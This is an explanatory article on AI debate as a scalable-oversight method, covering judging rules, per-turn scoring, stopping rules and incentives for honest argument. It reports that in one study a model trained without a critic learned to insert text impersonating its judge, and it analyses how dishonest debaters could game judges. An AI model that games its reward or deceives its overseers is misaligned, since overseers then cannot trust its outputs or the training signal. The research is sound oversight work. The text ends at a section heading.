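# Scoring AI debates turn by turn, and when a judge can rule before the debate is over

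## AI debate, its judge, and the problem of stopping

AI debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more or reason better than they do. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue against each other about a question, and a judge weaker than either of them gives a verdict on which answer to accept. The judge may be a person, another AI model or a fixed procedure. Developers can use the verdict to train the debaters, and anyone who wants an answer can use it to decide what to believe. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Later researchers have changed who speaks and for how long, what the judge scores, and what ends the debate.

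Debate belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems whose work the supervisor cannot check. Physicists faced this problem after OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that an unreleased model had made a large step on the Yang–Mills problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five outside physicists accepted the result two weeks later, although its members said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page prose proof. They could accept it because the model had also written the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

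Even so, the physicists had the hard task of determining whether the theorem the computer had checked was the one OpenAI had announced. The committee's statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), records that the formal theorem first offered was a bit too weak. The physicists had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed.

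Most questions can't be settled by a proof checker like Lean or by a committee. No program can certify that a piece of policy advice is sound, or that a million lines of code contain no back door. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) expect even experts to struggle to evaluate the outputs of advanced systems directly. Debate appeals to them because the judge only has to decide between competing solutions rather than solve the problem.

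### Judging an argument instead of an answer

Irving and his co-authors use the board game Go to explain why judging a debate could be easier than judging an answer on its own. When a strong Go program picks the move it considers best, a novice cannot tell whether the move is any good. But if a second copy of the program plays against that move until the game ends, the novice can count the score. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's plain-language post accompanying the paper, compares the debaters to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

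A debate in ordinary language is supposed to work as follows. A debater gives a false answer and supports it with reasons. Because the answer is false, at least one of the reasons must be false or fail to support it, and the opponent points to that one. The first debater then has to defend that reason with further reasons, and the opponent picks out a bad one among those. This continues until the dispute is about something the judge can check.

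A debate has an underlying argument tree, made up of a claim, the subclaims that support it, their own subclaims, and so on. For example, "the parcel will arrive by Friday" rests on "it left on Wednesday" and "delivery takes two days", and the two-day delivery rests on the road being open. People who disagree about the parcel only because they disagree about the road don't need to debate when the parcel left. The full tree may be far too large to show to anyone, but Irving and colleagues argue that one path through it is evidence about the rest if strong opponents chose the path.

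Debate depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Irving and his co-authors call this their central claim and say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question. It could fail if the judge clings to a prior belief or cannot follow even the smallest step in dispute.

Recent evidence suggests that debate can help human judges, but its effect on AI judges is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for a true and a false statement about little-known developments in science and technology. Human judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% after. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer produced no such gain. The starting figure was low partly because of the study's design, in which about half the judges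 began with a mistaken belief about the topic, and 57.6% is still too low to rely on much when there are only two choices. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, though that decline was just short of statistical significance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a reason for the unevenness. The researchers paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming and logic tasks, and compared debate with a format in which one model defends its own answer unopposed. Debate gave more accurate verdicts in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, neither condition held, and the judge tended to treat the criticism as testimony to summarize.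 The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are few, but the pattern fits the Go story, where the novice gains from the game only by counting the score.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each output gets a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Debate is one way to set that reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Google DeepMind. One model solves a mathematics problem as "Alice" and criticizes the solution as "Bob". A weaker model, which the researchers left untrained, reads both and decides whether Alice wins. They ask it eight times, and if six of the eight votes go to Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25.

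A payoff rule like this is effectively zero-sum, meaning that one debater gains exactly what the other loses. Alice's and Bob's rewards add up to one, but subtracting half a point from each would make the total zero without changing what either should do.

Each debater's best strategy depends on the other's, so theorists look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own. If two drivers meet on a narrow road and both keep left, they are in equilibrium, since neither would gain by swerving right. Both keeping right would also be an equilibrium, so a game can have several. An equilibrium of a debate is honest if both debaters argue honestly in it. Irving and his co-authors hoped that in every equilibrium of their game, both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they could. But OpenAI conceded from the start that nothing guarantees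 training will find such an equilibrium.

Errors by the judge do more damage in training than in a single decision. Elasky and colleagues point out that rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward, while accepting a wrong one teaches the model that flawed reasoning earns rewards. Kenton and colleagues saw this when they trained Alice without Bob. Alice learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, and her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. When Bob was included, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's best accuracy was about two percentage points higher. However, the researchers had to cap the length of Bob's criticisms, because in early runs without a cap Bob won almost every time by writing at length, which the judge favored.

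### Points, totals and verdicts

A judge can produce three different things that people often blur together when they say one side "won" a debate. A move score rates a single turn, a debater's total is the sum of their move scores, and a verdict is the judge's decision about which answer to accept.

Suppose the question is whether 1,001 is a prime number, meaning that no whole number divides it except 1 and itself. Ada argues that it is prime, and Ben argues that it is not. The judge can do any division a debater names but does not know which ones to try. A turn earns one point if the debater's statement is true and relevant to the question, and zero otherwise.

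Ada starts by saying that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide 1,001, which is correct. Ben replies that 17 does. The judge tries it, finds a remainder of 15, and gives him no credit. Ada adds that 19, 23, 29 and 31 also fail, which is correct too. Ben then says that 7 times 143 is 1,001.

The table also tracks the judge's credence, the probability the judge gives to an answer at a given point in the debate. The figures are invented, and the judge starts at 50%.

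| After turn | Move score | Ada's total | Ben's total | Credence that 1,001 is prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Ada) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| 2 (Ben) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 65% |
| 3 (Ada) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 85% |
| 4 (Ben) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0% |

Ada wins two to one on points even though her answer is wrong. She said nothing false along the way, while Ben did. A designer could repair the example by making the last turn worth ten points, but would choose that weight only if they already knew that one factor settles the question and a list of failed divisors does not.

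Another repair is to let the move score be the change in credence. The changes are then +10, +5, +20 and −85 percentage points. They add up to −50, which is exactly the distance from the judge's starting credence to the final one. Whatever the number of turns, the steps in between cancel:

(c₁ − c₀) + (c₂ − c₁) + … + (cₙ − cₙ₋₁) = cₙ − c₀

where cₖ is the credence after turn k. A total of this sort cannot disagree with the judge's final opinion. It is also no better than that opinion.

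Experimenters distinguish whether an answer is correct from how well it was argued. Kenton and colleagues tell their judge to rule on whether Alice's final answer is correct, not on the quality of her reasoning. Carro and colleagues ask their judge for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after the debate. Sam Bowman, describing experiments with human judges in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, wanted a judge to be able to think that one debater had done much better and still leave the answer at 50–50.

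Some designs reward each turn and add up the rewards. The alignment researcher Abram Demski proposed one in the essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. It relies on what he calls a defeater, a reply that convinces the judge that the previous argument fails. If you say that the bank is open because it is Monday, I reply that this Monday is a public holiday, and you give up, my reply was a defeater. If it was not a holiday and you believed me anyway, my reply was a false defeater, because your argument was sound. The judge may not be able to tell a true defeater from a false one when scoring the turn.

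### When can the judge rule?

Every debate needs a stopping rule to determine when the exchange ends and the judge decides. Sports have them too. A football match ends after ninety minutes plus any time the referee adds, while a tennis match ends when a player has won enough sets, however long that takes.

An example from Irving and colleagues shows why it is hard to decide when a debate should stop. Someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the judge switches to Alice. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who ruled on feeling sure could have ruled for Bob after his first turn or for Alice after her reply. Irving and his co-authors therefore reject the judge's certainty as a reason to stop. In their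 account, the debate ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns, but a debater who loses nothing by speaking again has little reason to do so.

A judge always rules after some turn n, and turn n + 1 might have changed the verdict. Hearing another turn doesn't necessarily help, because it may bring a false defeater and turn a right verdict into a wrong one. Ada and Ben's debate escapes this problem only at its fourth turn. After three turns the judge was 85% sure of a false claim. After the fourth, the judge had checked the multiplication, and no reply could undo it. Few disputes outside arithmetic end so conclusively, and for the rest, how bad the problem is depends on how the debate ends.

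Under a fixed limit, both sides know in advance which turn is the last. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume a fixed limit in their mathematical model, and most experiments use one too. Kenton's team ran debates of one to three turns in all, and Carro's team gave each debater three turns. The judge always gets to rule, but nobody can answer the closing statement, so a debater can save a lie for it. Carro's debaters write their turns simultaneously, so neither has the last word, but both closing statements still go unanswered.

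The effect of one more turn varies. Kenton's team found no advantage in giving Alice a rebuttal when the judge was at normal strength, but a clear advantage when they weakened the judge. Elasky and his co-authors removed the rebuttals from their debates and saw no measurable change in the judge's performance. These results are averages, though, and an average would not change if rebuttals corrected as many verdicts as they spoiled.

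If a debate ends at random, the debaters don't know which turn is the last. After each turn the debate stops with probability p, so at p = 10% it lasts ten turns on average if nobody concedes. Demski's proposal allows for this kind of ending. A debater who lies on any turn now risks being refuted. If a refuted debater would lose one point, the expected loss is 1 − p, or 0.9 points here, because one time in ten the debate ends before the opponent can reply. Lowering p brings the expected loss closer to a full point but makes the debate longer.

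With no turn limit, the debate continues for as long as either side has something to say. If one side concedes, the judge can rule without worrying about what that side might say next. If neither side ever concedes, the judge's credence may settle, moving from 70% to 80%, 85% and then 87%. A judge who knew how fast these changes were shrinking could stop early at a small risk. But the credence may also swing between 80% and 20% forever, as it would if every refutation had a convincing refutation of its own. The judge cannot tell from ten turns of testimony alone whether the credence will settle or keep swinging.

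## Judging once, at the end of a debate of fixed length

The simplest way to ensure a debate ends is to fix its length in advance and have the judge rule once, after the last turn. In the version Irving and colleagues proposed, each debater states an answer, the two take turns making short statements up to the limit, and a human judge then picks a winner without having scored the individual turns.

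The researchers suggested telling the judge that the winner is the debater "who said the most useful true thing". They also wanted the judge to follow two conventions that keep debates short and on a single path down the argument tree. First, a debater who switches answers loses, so in the holiday example Alice would lose if she dropped Alaska for Hawaii after Bob offered Bali. Second, a debater only has to refute one of the opponent's points, whereas competitive debaters lose credit for every argument they leave unanswered.

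### Adding eight numbers

Suppose the judge can add two numbers but gets lost in any longer sum. The question is what these eight numbers add up to:

7, 12, 5, 9, 14, 3, 8, 6

Ada says the total is 64, which is right, and Ben says 67. Ben supports his answer by splitting the list in half and giving a subtotal for each half. Ada picks the half whose subtotal she thinks is wrong, Ben splits that half, and they repeat this until only two numbers are left.

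| Round | Ben's claim | How Ben supports it | What Ada disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All eight make 67 | The first four make 33, the last four make 34 | The last four |
| 2 | The last four make 34 | 14 and 3 make 17, 8 and 6 make 17 | 8 and 6 |
| 3 | 8 and 6 make 17 | Nothing left to split | The judge adds them and gets 14 |

The judge does three additions (33 + 34, 17 + 17 and 8 + 6), while adding up the whole list would take seven. This works because if both halves were right and added up to the total, the total would be right too, so a false total must have at least one false half. Wherever Ben puts his extra three, Ada can pick the half that contains it at each step. If Ada had to defend 64 in the same way, Ben would find no false half to attack.

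The saving grows quickly with the length of the list. A list of 1,048,576 numbers needs twenty additions instead of more than a million. A commenter on *AI safety via market making*, a 2020 essay about a rival proposal, put the transcript's length at O(log N), meaning that it grows only with the logarithm of N, the number of items to add.

But the judge never checks that the first four numbers add up to 33. They do, but the judge's only evidence is that Ada could have challenged the figure and didn't. Elizabeth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, made the general point in a 2021 interview on Filan's AI alignment podcast. She said that a transcript convinces readers only if they assume the unchallenged answers are correct. Much of the argument over how to judge debates is about what justifies this assumption.

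### The comparison with PSPACE

The sum is a small version of an example Irving and colleagues used to show what debate could settle in theory. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some huge number. Bob says which half of the range she has miscounted, Alice splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test directly.

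Complexity theorists sort problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They call an amount polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square, and they usually treat polynomial time as practical. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the problems for which it can check a "yes" answer in polynomial time when given evidence for it. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Theorists believe PSPACE is far larger than P or NP. Working out perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on turns is in PSPACE, as is the prime count.

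To connect this with debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time and outputs 1 if Alice wins. Without debaters, H can settle the problems in P. If one debater supplies evidence, H can settle those in NP. If Bob may reply, Alice wins on question q when she has a statement x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every reply y that Bob could make. Further turns extend the pattern:

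there is an x₀ such that, for every x₁, there is an x₂ … such that H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Theorists already knew that every PSPACE problem has this form. Each such problem therefore has a polynomial-time judge under which perfect play, over polynomially many turns, gives the right answer.

The guarantee requires debaters who play perfectly, however much computing that takes, and a judge who never makes a mistake. It also lets the designer choose H to suit the problem. For the sum, H rules that Ben loses if his last pair doesn't add up, without evaluating the total. A person looking for the most useful true statement has no such program to follow, and the researchers call the result an analogy.

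They also considered questions too deep for the limit. Suppose a debate can last at most 100 moves and is about a game that could last longer. Alice can claim that 100 moves won't settle the question, then defend this by playing to delay while Bob plays to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her. If he doesn't, the judge has a reason to accept "we can't tell" as the answer. This only helps if the judge makes debaters defend that answer, because a debater who can always win by saying "we can't tell" will never answer anything.

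### A test on handwritten digits

The 2018 paper reported one experiment, which used pictures of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection instead of arguments. Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network to name a digit from a few inked pixels chosen at random. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. They then used this network as the judge. Two debaters saw the whole picture and took turns revealing one inked pixel each. One defended the true digit and the other a false one. The judge ruled for whichever of the two digits it scored higher.

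The honest debater won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The liar was a strong opponent because the researchers tried all nine false digits on each picture and counted the one that worked best for the liar.

Those figures depend on the liar naming a digit before the first pixel appears. When the liar did not have to name one and won on any wrong guess by the judge, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The honest debater also did better when it moved last. With four pixels and a liar that had not committed to a digit, it won 68.4% of the time moving last and 51.0% moving first. When the liar had to commit, the gap shrank to about three points.

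This is weak evidence about debates in ordinary language. The debaters could choose pixels to mislead the judge but could not fake one. Their moves came from a search program, not a trained model, and it tried out thousands of continuations against the judge before each move. Lies succeeded most often when the false digit was 8 or 9. The researchers blamed the rule that only inked pixels could be shown, which stopped an honest debater from pointing to a gap where an 8 would have a stroke. But commitment also matters in the sum, where Ada can corner Ben only because he can't revise his 67 once she has found the mistake.

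### Instructions that fail to reward the right argument

In July 2020 Demski asked what a human judge should do, using a similar sum as a test case. The halving argument works only if Ben splits his total, and Demski doubted that the obvious instructions would give Ben a reason to split it.

One option is to instruct the judge to rule for whichever answer seems more likely to be true. Demski thought this would give poor feedback early in training, when both debaters still make many false claims. A judge who catches Ben saying that 8 and 6 make 17 learns that his support is bad, but not that his total is wrong. If he had also put the first four numbers at 30 instead of 33, the two errors would have cancelled and he would have reached the correct total of 64. Ben's mistake also doesn't show that Ada is right. And if the judge doesn't trust either debater, splitting the list only produces more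 figures that the judge can't check.

A trusting judge causes a different problem late in training. Suppose Ada answers first and has learned to give the right answer. Ben has to give a different one, so he is usually lying, and the judge comes to believe Ada and discount Ben's attacks. Ada could then start making false claims without losing, so the judge's honest opinion would no longer be enough to keep her truthful. Demski allowed that a moderately trusting judge might avoid both problems, but he wanted to see the argument for it.

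Judges of high-school debates often follow a different instruction, accepting a statement unless the other side refutes it, and accepting the refutation unless someone refutes that. Demski dismissed this quickly because it rewards whoever speaks last. If Ada points out that 8 and 6 make 14 and Ben has the final turn, he can answer that she misread the list, and his answer stands because she has no turn left to reply. Ben would therefore do better to save a denial for the end than to break down his sum.

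Demski had more hope for a rule that the first debater to state a falsehood loses, where a falsehood is anything the judge comes to think is wrong, perhaps with the opponent's help. If neither debater states one, the judge gives an honest opinion. This rule seems to reward debaters for staying honest longer than their opponents, but it also rewards saying as little as possible. Suppose Ben answers first, says "67", and stops. Ada says "64, because the halves make 33 and 31". Ben calls her a liar and offers no figures. The judge can't add four numbers, so can't identify any statement as false, and rules for whichever debater seems more trustworthy. Splitting the list has only given Ben more to attack, and he wins if the judge expects the first speaker to have taken the right answer.

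None of the three instructions gives the judge a good reason to believe a figure that nobody has checked. Asking for the judge's honest opinion gives the figure no special weight, and under the first-falsehood rule, whether the judge believes it depends on the judge's prior trust. Letting unrefuted statements stand makes the judge believe the figure even if the opponent never had a chance to reply.

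### Christiano's induction on the turns that remain

Christiano answered that the judge should consider how many turns are left. With no turns left, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters have said. With T turns left, if neither side challenges the other, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended every statement in a debate of T − 1 turns.

For the sum, this builds up from pairs:

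- With T = 0, the judge can accept "8 and 6 make 14" by adding them.
- With T = 1, the judge can accept "the last four make 31, because the pairs make 17 and 14" if nobody objects, since either debater could have forced a check of a pair.
- With T = 2, the judge can accept "all eight make 64, because the halves make 33 and 31" for the same reason, one level up.

In general, T turns are enough for a list of 2^(T+1) numbers. With one turn left, the judge should not accept a total for all eight numbers. After a challenge, the debaters would be arguing about four numbers with no turn left to split them, so Ben could defend 34 as well as Ada could defend 31. Christiano expected judges to ignore a claim when a debater could defend the opposite equally well.

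His rule differs from letting every unrefuted statement stand, because a claim made on the last turn gets no credit for going unanswered. It also gives Ada a reason to split the list. If one debater justifies an answer and the other neither justifies a rival answer nor challenges the justification, the debater who gave reasons wins.

An informal game in the 2018 paper shows why silence can be informative. Irving and colleagues had two people argue about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel to the judge. If Alice says a point is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal that point and win. So if he reveals nothing, he has in effect admitted that she is right.

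The inference depends on Bob knowing that the claim is false, being able to show it, and expecting to gain by doing so. Christiano accepted that none of this holds at the start of training. Even at the end, he said, the judge only knows that neither debater expects to win a challenge by a significant margin. That may be enough for sums, because each half is smaller than the whole and every path ends in an addition that the judge can do. A policy dispute may never reduce to anything so easy to check. If two conflicting answers can both withstand N turns of attack, it isn't clear what the judge should conclude, and Christiano called this the open research question. He hoped that judges could draw stronger conclusions as N grew.

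Demski, who preferred a random ending, also objected to telling the debaters how long the debate would last. They could save a lie for the last turn, or use the second-to-last turn to tell a lie that takes two turns to expose. Christiano thought the problem was smaller than it looked, because a judge with no turns left should believe only what is nearly self-evident and carry the doubt about everything else back up to the original question.

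### Kosoy's case for the honest judge

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who joined the discussion, thought the judge should give an honest opinion. She was thinking of yes-or-no questions where the designer assigns each debater a side. If Ada must argue that the total is below 65 and Ben that it isn't, neither has had first choice of the answers, so the judge has no reason to trust one more than the other. To address the poor feedback early in training, Kosoy suggested that the debaters could also learn from other data, for example by starting with records of human debates.

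Demski agreed that assigned sides greatly reduced his worry. But they also require one debater to argue for something false, so there can't be an equilibrium in which both tell the truth. Success then depends on whether the other debater can expose the falsehood in time. Demski also relayed a practical objection that many seemingly yes-or-no questions are best answered with "it depends" or "both are wrong", so a debate that forces a choice may turn into a quarrel about wording.

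Kosoy's proposal removes the judge's bias, but it doesn't help the judge add four numbers. She was sceptical of factored cognition, the idea that people can solve hard problems by breaking them into pieces small enough for one person to handle. She argued that debate could still be useful without it if AI systems find answers much faster than people do but can explain them in full. An honest judge works well in such cases, and needs no special rule to reward a debater who points out, for example, that 7 times 143 is 1,001. The disagreement is about arguments too large to show the judge, which were the ones Christiano mostly cared about.

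### Moving the debate to the disputed subclaim

When Demski pressed Christiano for a complete procedure, Christiano pointed him to a set of rules that OpenAI researchers had already tried out on people. *Writeup*, published by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues in February 2020, describes debates about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Free-form debates didn't work reliably even with very capable judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject.

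The researchers therefore restricted what debaters could discuss. In each round, both sides support their position with two to four short claims and object to parts of the other side's argument. A debater who receives an objection can concede it, in which case it becomes part of that debater's own argument, or challenge it. One challenged objection then becomes the subject of the next round. The debate ends when no challenged objections are left or when it reaches a maximum depth, and whoever wins the final round wins the debate.

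These rules deal with Ben's refusal to explain himself. He has to support his 67, and if he challenges Ada's objection to the last four numbers, the next round is only about those four. The judge doesn't have to decide whether a mistake about 8 and 6 makes 67 less likely, because whoever loses the argument over 8 and 6 loses the debate.

The judge still has to be told how to interpret what the debaters leave unargued. Barnes and colleagues told judges who ruled before the maximum depth to assume that they would probably have accepted any objection a debater conceded, and that nobody had left an obvious good objection unraised. The researchers were fairly sure that these assumptions were wrong. A debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by making any objection with better odds than that, and an opponent may concede a bad objection if contesting it is riskier than accepting it. What the judge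 should infer depends on how the debaters behave, which depends on what they expect the judge to infer.

Judges also had to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so anyone caught lying should lose. The researchers pointed out that this assumption can make honesty the best strategy even if it is false, as long as it makes an honest debater beat a dishonest one more than half the time. But training may never produce honest debaters if judges don't reward a debater for becoming somewhat less dishonest.

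### Asking an earlier copy of the opponent

Splitting an argument into small pieces lets a dishonest debater use a phrase in one sense in one piece and in another sense elsewhere. Barnes and colleagues give an example in which a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10 (there are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7), two of them "between 5 and 10". If 5 counts as between 5 and 10, there are indeed two, but the total counts 5 twice. If 5 doesn't count, only 7 is left. The debater would like to use whichever meaning suits the piece being challenged.

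Cross-examination prevents a debater from changing what an earlier statement meant to suit the current dispute. The designers save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't tailor its answer. If it answers consistently, the opponent attacks the claim that its answer makes false, and if it doesn't, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. People can't be copied, so the researchers had to devise substitutes for this method in human debates, such as bringing in a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate.

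In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long. But it requires a debater to be unpredictable to an opponent that is a copy of itself while staying consistent with its own earlier copies. The researchers suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium, in which case training would have no stable strategies to converge to.

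### Paying to go deeper

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, had added a score penalty for steering the debate. They had considered picking one debater at random each round to choose the next topic, but a dishonest debater could raise the same question every time they were picked, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could check. Under the new rule, both sides say at the end of each round whether they will give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. If only one is willing, that debater loses the points and chooses. If both are willing, one of them is picked at random, and if neither is, the debate ends.

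Barnes explained the reasoning to Filan. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can pay several times to reach it and recover the cost by winning. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument has no mistake to find, so it can't recover what it pays. She worried about draws as much as about dishonest wins, because debates that usually end in a draw are useless.

Suppose a debater earns one point for winning and loses 0.1 for each choice she makes. Ada makes two choices to get from the full list to "8 and 6 make 17", so she finishes with 0.8 points. A search of ten steps would use up the whole point, so she wouldn't start. The list of 1,048,576 numbers takes nineteen steps, so the deduction would have to be below about 0.05. A designer who doesn't know how many steps it takes to reach a mistake can't be sure of setting the deduction low enough. Still, the deduction gives a debater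 with nothing useful to add a reason to stop, which the original resignation rule didn't.

Barnes and Christiano also changed how they scored uncertain claims. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98%, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whichever estimate looks better once the truth is known, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The researchers instead rewarded debaters according to how much the outcome favors one estimate over the other. In natural logarithms, the dishonest debater gains ln(0.9999/0.98), about 0.02, when the claim is true, and loses ln(0.02/0.0001), about 5.3, when it is false. On average, the dishonest debater loses about 0.09 per claim by exaggerating.

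### Answers that survive, and trees that never end

If an answer survives D steps of debate, the judge knows that an opponent who could choose the direction at each step did not reach a mistake within D steps. This is good evidence for the answer only if the opponent knew where to look, and Barnes and Christiano found false arguments so large that neither debater could locate the error. Even an opponent who knows exactly where the mistake is may need more than D steps to reach it.

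Some arguments never reach a final reason. Ben might say that the last four numbers make 34 because all eight make 67 and the first four make 33, and then say that all eight make 67 because the halves make 33 and 34. Each step is correct arithmetic, but the argument is circular. Another debater might keep giving new reasons forever.

Barnes claimed that the payments deal with both. If a true answer has a finite tree, meaning that every line of support eventually ends in something the judge can check, the honest debater will pay to reach those ends and win. If a false answer has only an endless tree, the honest debater can offer a different answer and decline to pay. The judge trusts no disputed claim, so the false answer gets no credit unless its defender pays to support it, and no amount of payment will complete that support. In Barnes's account, an answer with only an endless tree therefore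 loses to one with a finite tree and draws with one that has no support.

Demski thought this scheme might largely answer his concerns, though he was less worried about circular arguments than about argument trees that never end. He wasn't sure the scheme would work, and it looked to him quite different from the rules he had read. Barnes replied that she had meant to describe the same procedure. Demski worried more broadly that a dishonest debater could use a circular argument longer than the debate, or put the flaw too deep for the debate to reach.

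When a debate has a fixed length, the judge can't tell an argument tree that is too deep to finish from one that never ends. If Ada and Ben argue about the sum of sixteen numbers and have time for only two splits, Ada's correct total has a finite tree, but the debate stops while they still disagree about the sum of four numbers, which the judge can't add.

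## Scoring every move: Demski's plus one, minus two rule

In December 2020, Demski proposed scoring every turn as it happens and ending the debate at random, so that debaters could not save a lie for a turn they knew would be the last. Under the rules in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the judge can give an honest opinion throughout training and never has to assume that either side is truthful.

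One debater opens with a proposal, and then the two take turns. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new argument defeats the previous one, assuming nobody later defeats the new argument. If it does, the debater who made it gains one point and the other loses two. A debater who concedes or replies unconvincingly gains nothing. Points add up over the debate, which ends when neither debater has more to say. It can also end earlier, since it has a fixed probability of stopping after each turn.

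In Demski's example, someone who has found $100 asks what to do with it. AI 1 suggests buying a kitten. AI 2 objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and recommends taking donuts to work until the money runs out. AI 1 answers that a friend, Sally, would take the kitten, and that the person's health-conscious colleagues would eat few of the donuts, and AI 2 concedes.

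| Turn | AI 1's total | AI 2's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI 1 proposes a kitten | 0 | 0 |
| 2. AI 2 objects and proposes donuts | −2 | +1 |
| 3. AI 1 answers both points | −1 | −1 |
| 4. AI 2 concedes | −1 | −1 |

Both AIs end with the same total, although the argument for the kitten won. Demski intended the points for training the debaters, so the totals don't have to show which answer is better. AI 2 would have done better to concede on its first turn and stay at zero, because its objection, which was true but incomplete, gained it one point and then lost it two. AI 1 also lost points because it didn't mention Sally at the start. If it had, AI 2's objection to the kitten would have failed.

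### Bad arguments with flaws that someone can explain

The rule depends on an assumption about bad arguments, which is that each of them has a flaw somebody can explain to the judge.

The assumption grew out of a question about human values. In *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, Armstrong (2019) imagined a world that looks good but is terrible by our standards, and asked whether a trustworthy AI could always tell us what was wrong with it. A full description might be too complex for anyone to follow. But Armstrong thought the AI could at least give a summary, because it is hard to see how something could violate our values if nobody could say, even roughly, which ones. One commenter suggested that some bad worlds might be impossible to explain, just as some true mathematical statements have no proof, and Armstrong replied that this was what he feared.

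Armstrong's argument needs an AI that people can already trust. Demski couldn't assume one, and training an AI only to find objections would produce clever objections to everything, good or bad. He therefore also assumed that if an objection is bad, someone can explain why, and if that explanation is bad, someone can explain what is wrong with it, and so on at every level.

Demski had in mind a judge who is capable but easily swayed. Suppose an AI recommends a short route through a set of cities. The judge could add up the distances, but approves any route the AI calls "peaceful" or "democratic" without checking. Demski assumed that this judge would correct the mistake once the other debater explained it well enough.

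Some of his readers were doubtful. One pointed out that even when a flaw has a simple description, the judge may not see that the description fits the argument. Another thought that explaining what is wrong with a misleading argument often takes longer than making it. This commenter imagined a student with a popular-science grasp of quantum mechanics who has two superintelligent tutors and a week to prepare for a mathematical exam. One tutor wants to raise the student's mark and the other wants to lower it, and the student doesn't know which is which. The commenter expected the student to do badly, because well-chosen half-truths can easily wreck such a fragile understanding.

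These objections matter because the penalty only works if the refutation convinces the judge. Even if every lie has a flaw, an opponent who gets one short turn is unlikely to convince the judge of a flaw that takes an hour to explain.

### Why the loss is two points

Demski argued in words that losing one point is too little to deter a lie. A worked illustration shows why.

Suppose the debate ends after any given turn with probability p. A debater tells a lie that convinces the judge, and earns one point. If the debate continues, the opponent refutes the lie and the liar loses L points. On average, the lie is worth

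1 − (1 − p)L

A debater who concedes gets zero, so lying is the better choice whenever this figure is positive. At p = 10%, the lie is worth 1 − 0.9 = +0.1 if the loss is one point. If the loss is two points, the lie is worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, and the debater does better to concede.

The small gain when L = 1 comes entirely from the chance that the debate ends before the opponent can reply. If the debate could never end at random, the point the liar gained and the point they lost would cancel. Demski called this a wash and thought it too weak to keep debaters honest, since any chance that the opponent misses the refutation would make lying the better choice.

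A two-point loss deters lying only when p is below one half. At p = 60%, the opponent gets to reply 40% of the time, so a lie earns an average of 1 − (0.4 × 2) = +0.2 points. Making debates very short to save the judge's time would therefore reward lying.

So far the refutation has always worked. Now suppose it works with probability r, which covers finding the flaw, choosing to mention it and convincing the judge. With a loss of two points, the lie is worth 1 − 2(1 − p)r, so the rule deters it only if

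r > 1 / (2(1 − p))

| Chance of ending after each turn | Average length if nobody concedes | Success rate that refutations must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 turns | 50.5% |
| 10% | 10 turns | 55.6% |
| 25% | 4 turns | 66.7% |
| 40% | 2.5 turns | 83.3% |

Longer debates help up to a point, but an opponent who refutes a lie less than half the time won't deter it, however long the debate is.

### When an honest critic does better to keep quiet

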